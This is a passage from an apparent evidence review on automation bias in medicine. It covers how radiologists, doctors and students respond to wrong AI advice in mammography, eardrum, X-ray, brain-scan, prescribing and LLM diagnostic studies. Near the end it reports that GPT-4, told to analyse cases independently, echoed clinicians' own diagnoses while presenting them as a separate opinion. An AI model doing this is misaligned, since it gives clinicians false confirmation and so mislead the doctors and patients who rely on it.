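At the break-even point, doctors working alone would be right about 78% of the time, so an AI can be somewhat less accurate than the doctors it advises and still improve their decisions. This is possible because doctors reject some of its errors and accept most of its corrections.

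In this example, doctors who always followed the AI would be right for 900 patients, ten more than the doctors who used their judgement. A warning that made doctors more sceptical might save 10 of the 35 lost decisions, but it would do net harm if it also led them to reject the AI's advice for more than 10 of the 900 patients it was right about.

The 72% applies only to the invented numbers. Goddard's figures give a break-even accuracy of about 48%, assuming that all improvements followed correct advice and all new errors followed wrong advice. The GPs in that study gained more from correct advice, partly because only half of their initial prescriptions were correct.

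The four percentages would not stay fixed in reality either. If the AI became less accurate, doctors might notice and trust it less, which would reduce the harm from each error. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested student and qualified radiographers with a model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The participants' trust in the model fell during the study, although each of them saw only three of the examinations. If doctors become less vigilant with a very accurate AI, as AHRQ warns, each of its rare errors will do more damage.

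A hospital also can't assume that the AI will be as accurate on its own patients as it was in earlier tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

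### Who loses when the average improves

An AI that is accurate enough on average may still fall below the break-even point for some patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data, and that the AI is right about only 60 of them but 840 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If doctors respond to right and wrong advice as before, they will make the right decision for 71 of the 100 patients in this group with the AI, compared with 77 without it. For everyone else, right decisions rise from 723 to 819. The total still rises from 800 to 890, so nobody would notice the loss without analysing the group separately.

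*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a similar result from a Swedish experiment. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The AI was wrong about 31% of the women with cancer and 4% of the healthy women. With the AI, the radiologists made more correct decisions (610, up from 562) but caught fewer cancers (284, down from 307).

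Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. With AI, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and missed 23 more cancers. That is about three false alarms avoided for each extra cancer missed, which few people would accept. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, a similar fall in sensitivity would barely change the total number of correct decisions. Researchers therefore need to report missed disease and false alarms separately, as well as results for different groups of patients.

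### Why rates from experiments may not hold in practice

Most estimates of automation bias come from experiments with far more errors than clinicians would normally see. Sánchez makes this criticism of a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which a supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases. The advice in Goddard's study was wrong just as often. Researchers plant so many errors because, if the AI erred once in 100 cases, a doctor would have to read 1,000 cases to see ten errors.

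A high error rate in an experiment makes the total harm look larger than it would be in practice. Its effect on the share of wrong advice that doctors follow is less clear. Doctors who keep noticing mistakes may become suspicious, and the experiment would then understate how readily they follow a system that has been right for months.

The measured bias also depends on which cases researchers choose for the planted errors. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of patients, and doctors may find the same patients difficult. If researchers plant errors in easy cases, doctors may spot them more often than they would in practice. In the study by Hedman and colleagues, however, the three images with wrong advice were unusually hard. Only 41% of unaided answers were correct on these images, compared with 67% on the others. They acknowledge that this may have inflated their measure of automation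 bias. With only three such images, a different selection could easily have changed the result.

Vignettes and still images also give doctors fewer ways to resolve a doubt. Hedman's participants had 30 seconds per image and could not test whether the eardrum moved, which is important for detecting fluid behind it. The cases in the Japanese trial contained only the patient's history and vital signs. A doctor who cannot examine the patient or order another test has more reason to defer to the software, so these studies may overstate the problem. But they also leave out the interruptions and competing tasks that make checking harder on a ward.

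*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a more realistic simulation. Doctors entered a mock intensive-care unit, examined a mannequin, looked through patient data and prescribed treatment for six sepsis cases, while an experimenter played the nurse. This gave them other evidence to check, though they knew no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

Knowing that they are in a study can change how clinicians make decisions, even without AI. The mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used had been read in routine screening years earlier, when radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, readers working without AI caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the test set and became quicker to suspect it. But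 these readers were not the radiologists who had done the original screening, two of them were co-authors of the paper, and they lacked the earlier images and medical histories available in routine screening. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of being tested, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to use error rates from a test set as estimates for a clinic.

Measuring automation bias in real care avoids some of these problems but creates others. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, discuss a program from Singapore that estimates an emergency patient's risk of death. They argue that a randomised trial may not be feasible, partly because getting consent could delay urgent care. The developers have instead proposed a six-month "silent trial", in which the program calculates scores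 but nurses do not see them. This would measure the program's accuracy and provide a baseline of what nurses decide without it, but it would not show how they respond to its advice.

Once staff can see the scores, their response may change the outcomes needed to check those scores. A patient the program correctly identifies as in danger may get faster treatment and survive, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that false positives may also appear to be true ones. If a doctor treats a patient for sepsis because of a mistaken alert and records sepsis as the diagnosis, the alert will count as correct in the hospital's data.

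## Evidence from scans and other medical images

Medical images suit research on automation bias because many people can read the same image, with and without software, and a biopsy or later follow-up usually shows which readings were right. Breast screening has the longest record of this research, beginning with software much simpler than today's AI.

### Older software for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark spots on a mammogram for the reader to examine. In a British trial of one product, R2 ImageChecker, 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms with and without it. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

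*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what happened when the software missed a cancer. The researchers gave 20 readers from the trial 60 new mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and showed them the software's marks. The readers knew the software as a sensitive tool, and nobody warned them that it had missed 20 of these 30 cancers. They caught so few cancers that the researchers then gave the same images to 19 other readers without the marks. The table shows how often each group recalled the women with cancer.

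| What the software did | Readers with software | Readers without |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The bottom row appears to show a large omission effect. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the images, but the gap remained (33% against 54%) when the researchers excluded six that experienced readers considered undetectable.

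The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, which is a weakness. The group with software also did somewhat worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would not easily explain why the gap was almost three times as large for cancers with no marks. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers either searched unmarked images less carefully or noticed something ambiguous and took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

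The original trial's average may also have hidden differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed its data and found that the software raised the sensitivity of 44 readers by 1.6 percentage points on easier cancers. But for the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases, sensitivity fell by 14.5 points on difficult cancers. The researchers defined these groups after seeing the data, and one group had only six readers, so this is a hypothesis rather than an established effect.

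Later experiments found a similar pattern of omission errors. According to *The message matters*, readers miss fewer cancers when CAD highlights them correctly, but when it doesn't, they miss more than they would without CAD. The older software also seems to have caused false alarms in ordinary practice. Patient Care Online describes a study of 43 facilities in which specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at the seven that adopted CAD.

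### The experiment with a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on modern AI advice that is also the best known. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors choose the next step in a woman's care. The radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had actually simulated the AI, which let them control when it was wrong.

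The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system before the errors began. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
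|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists (more than 15 years of experience on average) were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

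The fall of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the experiment had no unaided readings and the gap includes any benefit they got from correct suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

The experiment shows that a plausible label and ten good answers were enough to make specialists vulnerable to wrong advice, but it does not show how often a real product would mislead them.

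### Later experiments with real mammography AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is an eye-tracking study of how readers responded to real mistakes by a commercial AI system made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

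With AI, readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked as suspicious, which is the opposite of what automation bias would cause. Specificity on those 14 cases rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot for recall without AI, and only two did with it. The AI had put three marks on that woman's images, but with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured the readers more than the marks alarmed them.

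Alternatively, the readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. All of them read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from a general change between rounds. The eye-tracking only modestly supports the idea that they searched less with AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This difference is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and then dismissed it.

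AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, that planted smaller errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers took a real AI's recommendations and shifted 30% of them by one BI-RADS category. When radiologists saw the altered advice before judging, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they judged first and saw the advice afterwards, they changed their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (34%).

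The two rates are close, which suggests that making a judgement first gave little protection. But the comparison is inexact, because the 36% presumably includes some cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway. These rates are also compatible with the much higher error rates in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who counted every wrong rating, whether or not it matched the suggestion.

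Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases in which the AI was wrong, so their results are weak evidence of its overall value. In another eye-tracking experiment, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it, though neither sensitivity nor specificity clearly changed.

Readers also reject correct advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI served as the first reader and a person as the second. Across 1,760 readings, the second readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these. Some of the 32 may have been omission errors, although people might have missed them without AI too. The AI had correctly flagged the other 13, but the second readers dismissed them, and a hospital that worried only about excessive trust would overlook these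 cases.

### Limb X-rays, eardrums and brain scans

Studies of other images allow a better test of whether experience protects people, because they recorded how different groups did without AI.

Rainey and colleagues recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave an opinion on the plain images, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The model produced the errors itself, rather than the researchers planting them. It had performed well in the laboratory but did poorly on these examinations, and it gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence.

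Across all examinations, the heatmap barely changed accuracy (52.2% before, 52.8% after), but the diagnosis raised it to 60.6%. On examinations that contained an abnormality, the heatmap made participants less accurate, and their accuracy recovered only after they saw the diagnosis. Scores may have been low throughout partly because about 43% of participants took part on a mobile phone.

The eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues had 259 participants, from medical students to doctors with more than a decade of experience. Its fictitious AI was right about 18 of the 21 pictures. Overall accuracy rose from 64% without the advice to 75% with it, still below the 86% that participants would have reached by following it every time. But when participants answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, they abandoned their answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). They did so in only 9% of cases when the advice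 agreed with them, so second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

Doctors look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, on scans of the brain's blood vessels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 cases with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where a vessel branches off, and the correct response was to rate those scans as unremarkable.

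The table shows how often each group was right about cases in which the AI was wrong.

| Images | Group | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrums | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| | Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| | Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |
| Limb X-rays | Student radiographers | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| | Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% |
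| Brain scans | Inexperienced readers | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced readers | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced readers | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The brain scans provide the clearest evidence that experience protects against automation bias. All three groups performed about equally well without AI, but false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced readers and did not affect the very experienced ones. However, each group had only 30 readings of these cases, and all the AI's errors were false alarms. An expert who knows what a harmless vessel looks like can reject a false mark by looking at it, but when the AI misses something, there is no mark to check.

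In the eardrum study, the effect of experience depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. Wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points and the students' by 18, so by this measure experience seems to have made no difference. As a share of what each group got right without help, the students lost about half and the experienced doctors about a third. The experienced doctors still did best with wrong advice, mainly because they knew more to begin with.

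The X-ray results show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers, but the final figures are based on only 53 and 39 decisions, and neither fall is clearly distinguishable from chance. Students reported changing their minds more often, after 33% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

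Which cases the AI got wrong may have mattered as much as who was reading the images. In the eardrum study, the AI made its errors on pictures that people also found difficult. In the X-ray study, participants working without the AI's help were more accurate on the examinations it got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). They therefore had a better chance of recognising the AI's mistakes, which may be why wrong advice did less damage in the X-ray study.

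These studies suggest that experience reduces automation bias but does not reliably prevent it. Beginners rely more on the advice because they have less knowledge to check it against. But experienced screeners in the study by Taib and colleagues missed many more cancers when the AI missed them, and in the old CAD trial, CAD may have hindered the best readers most. A hospital can't assume that a senior doctor's review of the output will remove the problem.

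### What trials in real screening can show

Results from working screening programmes are much more encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's national programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, up from 7.0, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The German programme with the "normal" tag and the safety net detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons were not randomised, so differences between the groups may account for part of the improvement. The Swedish MASAI trial, which was randomised, also found more cancers with AI.

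These totals can hide cases in which the AI led a radiologist to miss a cancer. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are a better indicator of such misses. If radiologists in MASAI had missed many more tumours because they relied too heavily on low AI scores, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89).

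This is the strongest reassurance available about AI's net effect on missed cancers. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with a substantial fall in interval cancers or a modest rise. Even if the total were unchanged, radiologists could have overlooked some women's cancers because of a low AI score, while the AI helped to find a similar number in other women.

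The trial's totals are not enough to identify those women. Researchers would have to take the interval cancers that had low AI scores, establish which were visible on the original images, and ask radiologists who had not seen the scores to read those images among ordinary cases. Even then, the cause of a missed cancer would be hard to identify, because a low score in MASAI both influenced the radiologist's expectations and meant that one radiologist read the images instead of two.

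The German programme does provide some evidence on cases in which the AI was wrong. Radiologists found 20 cancers despite the "normal" tag, which shows that they did not simply follow it. But this figure does not indicate how many visible cancers, if any, they missed because of the tag, since those would come to light only later.

In a different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement worked better than conventional reading. A low score could not have made the initial readers less vigilant, so at least some of the benefit of AI does not depend on showing them its advice. Automation bias could still have affected the consensus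 meeting.

### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

Deskilling could leave doctors less able to spot an AI's mistakes. The evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Its main quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raises this rate. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it.

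Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced it into routine practice. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

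A fall of six percentage points would be serious if AI caused it, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations. Researchers compared two periods in existing records and did not assign anyone to use AI. The patients may have differed between the periods, particularly if doctors began choosing which ones to examine with AI. Seasonal changes or a trend that had already begun could also have contributed. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences that were recorded.

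Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may have kept the skill but grown used to waiting for a prompt, in which case a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore their performance. Following the same doctors for longer, alongside a comparison group that never used AI, would help to distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for prompts.

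## Evidence from written advice to doctors and patients

A written diagnosis from an LLM takes longer to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide, but someone reading a written diagnosis has to compare its reasons, which usually sound sensible, with everything else known about the patient. Researchers also find written diagnoses harder to score, because they seldom have a biopsy to confirm the answer and mostly rely on experts to judge responses to vignettes.

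### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues directly tested how doctors respond when an LLM is wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They could use ordinary reference sources and could also choose to read diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

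Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half had access to the model's unaltered advice in all six. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. If doctors could identify them, the vignettes contained the contrary evidence that the definition of automation bias requires.

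*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) set out its scoring in advance. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, the final choice and the next steps could each earn two points if fully correct or one if partly correct. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor belonged to.

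The preprint gives these results:

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't exactly match what one gets by subtracting the averages.

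Both averages for the second group combine three cases with errors in the advice and three without. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the whole 14-point gap came from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points. About 30% of the doctors never opened the advice, so the errors could not have misled them. Among those who did open it, the gap on the cases with errors might have been about 40 points. These estimates are rough because a doctor who noticed an error in one case may have distrusted good advice in the next, in which case some of the loss occurred on the cases without errors.

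The same reasoning gives a more reassuring figure for the final diagnosis. If doctors in the second group were right in 90.5% of cases when the available advice was sound, they must have been right in about 62% when it was flawed to average 76.1%. However, some avoided being misled by the flawed advice because they did not read it.

The main weakness is that both groups received AI advice. The public record lists the comparison group as "No Intervention", but its members could also read ChatGPT's recommendations. The gap between the groups' scores therefore doesn't measure how much harm the errors did. Suppose that on the flawed cases the doctors with correct advice scored 85% and the doctors with wrong advice scored 57%. If doctors working alone would have scored 75%, the errors lowered scores by 18 points, and the other 10 points of the gap are the benefit of correct advice. If doctors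 working alone would have scored 57%, the errors did no net harm.

A separate trial of 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to an LLM improves the reasoning of doctors trained to use one. It can't supply the baseline missing from the trial by Qazi and colleagues, because nobody randomly assigned doctors between the two trials. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information from any source might have had the same effect, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues doesn't rule this out.

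The trial was also small, with 22 doctors in each group instead of the planned 25. That was enough to detect a difference of this size, but the result also depends on three planted errors, and three others might have been easier or harder to spot. The trial does show that these doctors could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a possible remedy.

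### Advice about treatment

Prescribing software gave doctors written advice long before LLMs did. It shows a short warning when a doctor enters a prescription that seems dangerous, for instance because two drugs interact. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested these alerts on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, and included the condition that the Pakistani trial lacked.

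Each student worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Every scenario had a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. In a third of the scenarios, the software warned about the unsafe medicine. In another third, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the alerts were off, and the students knew this.

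| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The software caused both kinds of automation bias. When it failed to flag an unsafe medicine, students missed the problem far more often than they did without the software (an omission error). When it raised a false alarm, most students followed it (a commission error).

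The students could also easily check whether an alert was right, because the system included an authoritative drug reference. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check, and that they should believe the reference if the two conflicted. The reference had the same role as the gauges in Skitka's flight simulation, so there is little doubt that contrary evidence was available. Experienced prescribers would presumably do better than these students, who missed half of the unsafe medicines when unaided.

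These figures also give an estimate of how accurate the alerts must be to reduce errors overall. Counting both kinds of error, students made about 0.57 errors per scenario without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. Correct alerts therefore prevented about 0.43 errors per scenario, and wrong alerts added about 0.86. The software would reduce the total only if it was right in more than about two thirds of scenarios. This calculation gives a withheld painkiller the same weight as a lethal prescription, so a hospital would want to count the two separately.

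Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated scenarios had a clear effect on automation bias, though Lyell and colleagues expected both to increase it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a heavy workload makes people rely on automation. However, the complicated scenarios were hardly more difficult than the simpler ones for students working without alerts. Interrupted students could also see from half-completed orders on the screen where they had stopped, and a busy ward offers fewer such reminders.

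LLMs can advise on the whole plan for a patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 50 US physicians about one case of possible heart disease. The physicians watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk, and saw an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their minds. The researchers had prepared the advice for the first two questions, and for the last two the physicians could chat with the model.

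The researchers made two versions of the video, one with a white man as the patient and one with a Black woman, to test whether AI advice would also introduce or worsen bias. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman, a similar improvement of roughly 0.7 of a question per physician in both groups.

Much of it came from the first question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week. Many of those who answered incorrectly accepted the correction.

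This study is good evidence that doctors will revise a treatment decision when an LLM disagrees with them. It does not show automation bias, because the researchers planted no errors and the software is meant to help doctors correct wrong answers. Doctors' willingness to revise their decisions could do harm if the model were wrong.

Goh and colleagues found a way this could happen. During their study, which ran until August 2023, repeated tests produced advice with much the same meaning each time. In May 2024 they entered the same case into newer versions of ChatGPT, which sometimes recommended the stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer most of the physicians had started with. These versions could have confirmed a doctor's mistake that the earlier version corrected.

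Many physicians in the study pasted the case or the question into the chat and waited for an answer. Others used it to check something they already believed, such as whether a certain drug was unsuitable. Some argued with it, asking why it had left out a particular treatment. Those who argued were probably less likely to accept an error, but the study did not test this.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The physicians knew the study was about how AI might influence their decisions, and a researcher watched them over a video call. GPT-4 could not view the ECG, so it received a text description, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians seem to have missed. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without it.

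### Risk estimates for breast lesions

LLM advice can also be a number with a short interpretation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Türkiye 15 invented breast-imaging cases, with written descriptions in place of images. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them.

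Each case came with a sentence giving the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. In one version the estimate agreed with the experts, and in the other the researchers made it wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Every resident saw each case once, with the right or wrong estimate assigned at random. They assigned a BI-RADS category and then chose a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up scan or ordinary annual screening.

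| Residents | AI estimate | Right BI-RADS category | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | Right | 57.3% | 77.3% |
| Years 1–3 | Wrong | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5 | Right | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Years 4–5 | Wrong | 85.3% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates had a large effect on the junior residents and almost none on the senior ones. The effect was largest when the patient had cancer. In those cases, junior residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was right, but in only 12 of 25 when it was wrong. In a clinic, some of those mistakes would delay a biopsy.

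The junior residents seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong estimates, since they rated their confidence in them at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. Senior residents gave the wrong estimates a 1. Among all residents who put a case in the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% still chose the next step that fitted the estimate. Reminding doctors to look carefully would not prevent this kind of error, because these residents had read the evidence correctly and then acted against it.

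Residents with four or five years of training resisted wrong advice surprisingly well, given that much more experienced radiologists did badly in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. One likely reason is that a text report describes the important features, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the category. On a real mammogram, the reader has to find and interpret those features first. Another likely reason is that the errors were large. A senior resident can easily reject a low risk score for a lesion with obviously malignant features, but might accept an estimate that is off by ten points.

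As in the Pakistani trial, nobody worked without AI advice, so the 32-point fall among juniors may overstate the harm. Each group had only ten residents, who filled in an online form without supervision. Because the researchers created the errors on purpose, the results do not show how often GPT-4 Turbo would make such errors by itself.

### When the AI speaks first and when it speaks second

A doctor can read the AI's opinion before or after thinking about a case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with 70 US clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They wanted to improve on the result of an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which physicians with GPT-4 did hardly any better than physicians without it, although the model alone did much better than both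 groups.

Everett's team suspected that the way doctors used the model was part of the problem. They wrote detailed instructions telling GPT-4 to analyse the case, list where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Clinicians could then discuss the case with it. They had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones as in the 2024 trial, and the researchers reminded them that the AI could make mistakes.

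The researchers assigned 27 clinicians to read the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered with ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Their first answers served as the baseline.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median rounded up.

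Clinicians did better with the AI in either order, and the three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for a patient, the group that saw the AI first did better by 8.9 points. This is weak evidence for letting the AI go first, because the AI was better than the clinicians on these cases, and anything that made them defer to it more would have raised their scores. If the researchers had planted errors, the same deference might have lowered their scores.

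In the group that saw the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw its advice and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). All but one of the 12 fell by a single point out of four. Everett and colleagues take these cases as a warning that AI advice can interfere with good judgement, though some may just reflect second thoughts.

Clinicians who consulted the AI second pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The instructions told the model to finish its independent analysis before considering those answers, but unexpectedly, it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

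The model may therefore repeat a doctor's wrong first idea in what appears to be a separate opinion. Nearly all the participants said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. That added confidence is justified only if the AI's opinion was independent of theirs. Letting doctors answer first makes them less likely to copy the AI, but the model may repeat their answer if the software passes it on.

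The model itself made at least one error in the trial. It described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), slightly below the threshold for one. A participant pointed this out and the model agreed. An error like this is easy to overlook in a long and otherwise sensible answer, even though readers can easily catch it by checking the temperature in the vignette.

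Everett's team credits its own design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, since the model's own scores were similar in both. But about a third of the clinicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer one, so practice with chatbots may explain part of the gain.

### Patients who ask the AI themselves

Everyone who received the advice in these experiments had medical training or was about to complete it. Many patients now ask a chatbot directly. DHInsights cites a poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which one in three people said they used AI for health advice.

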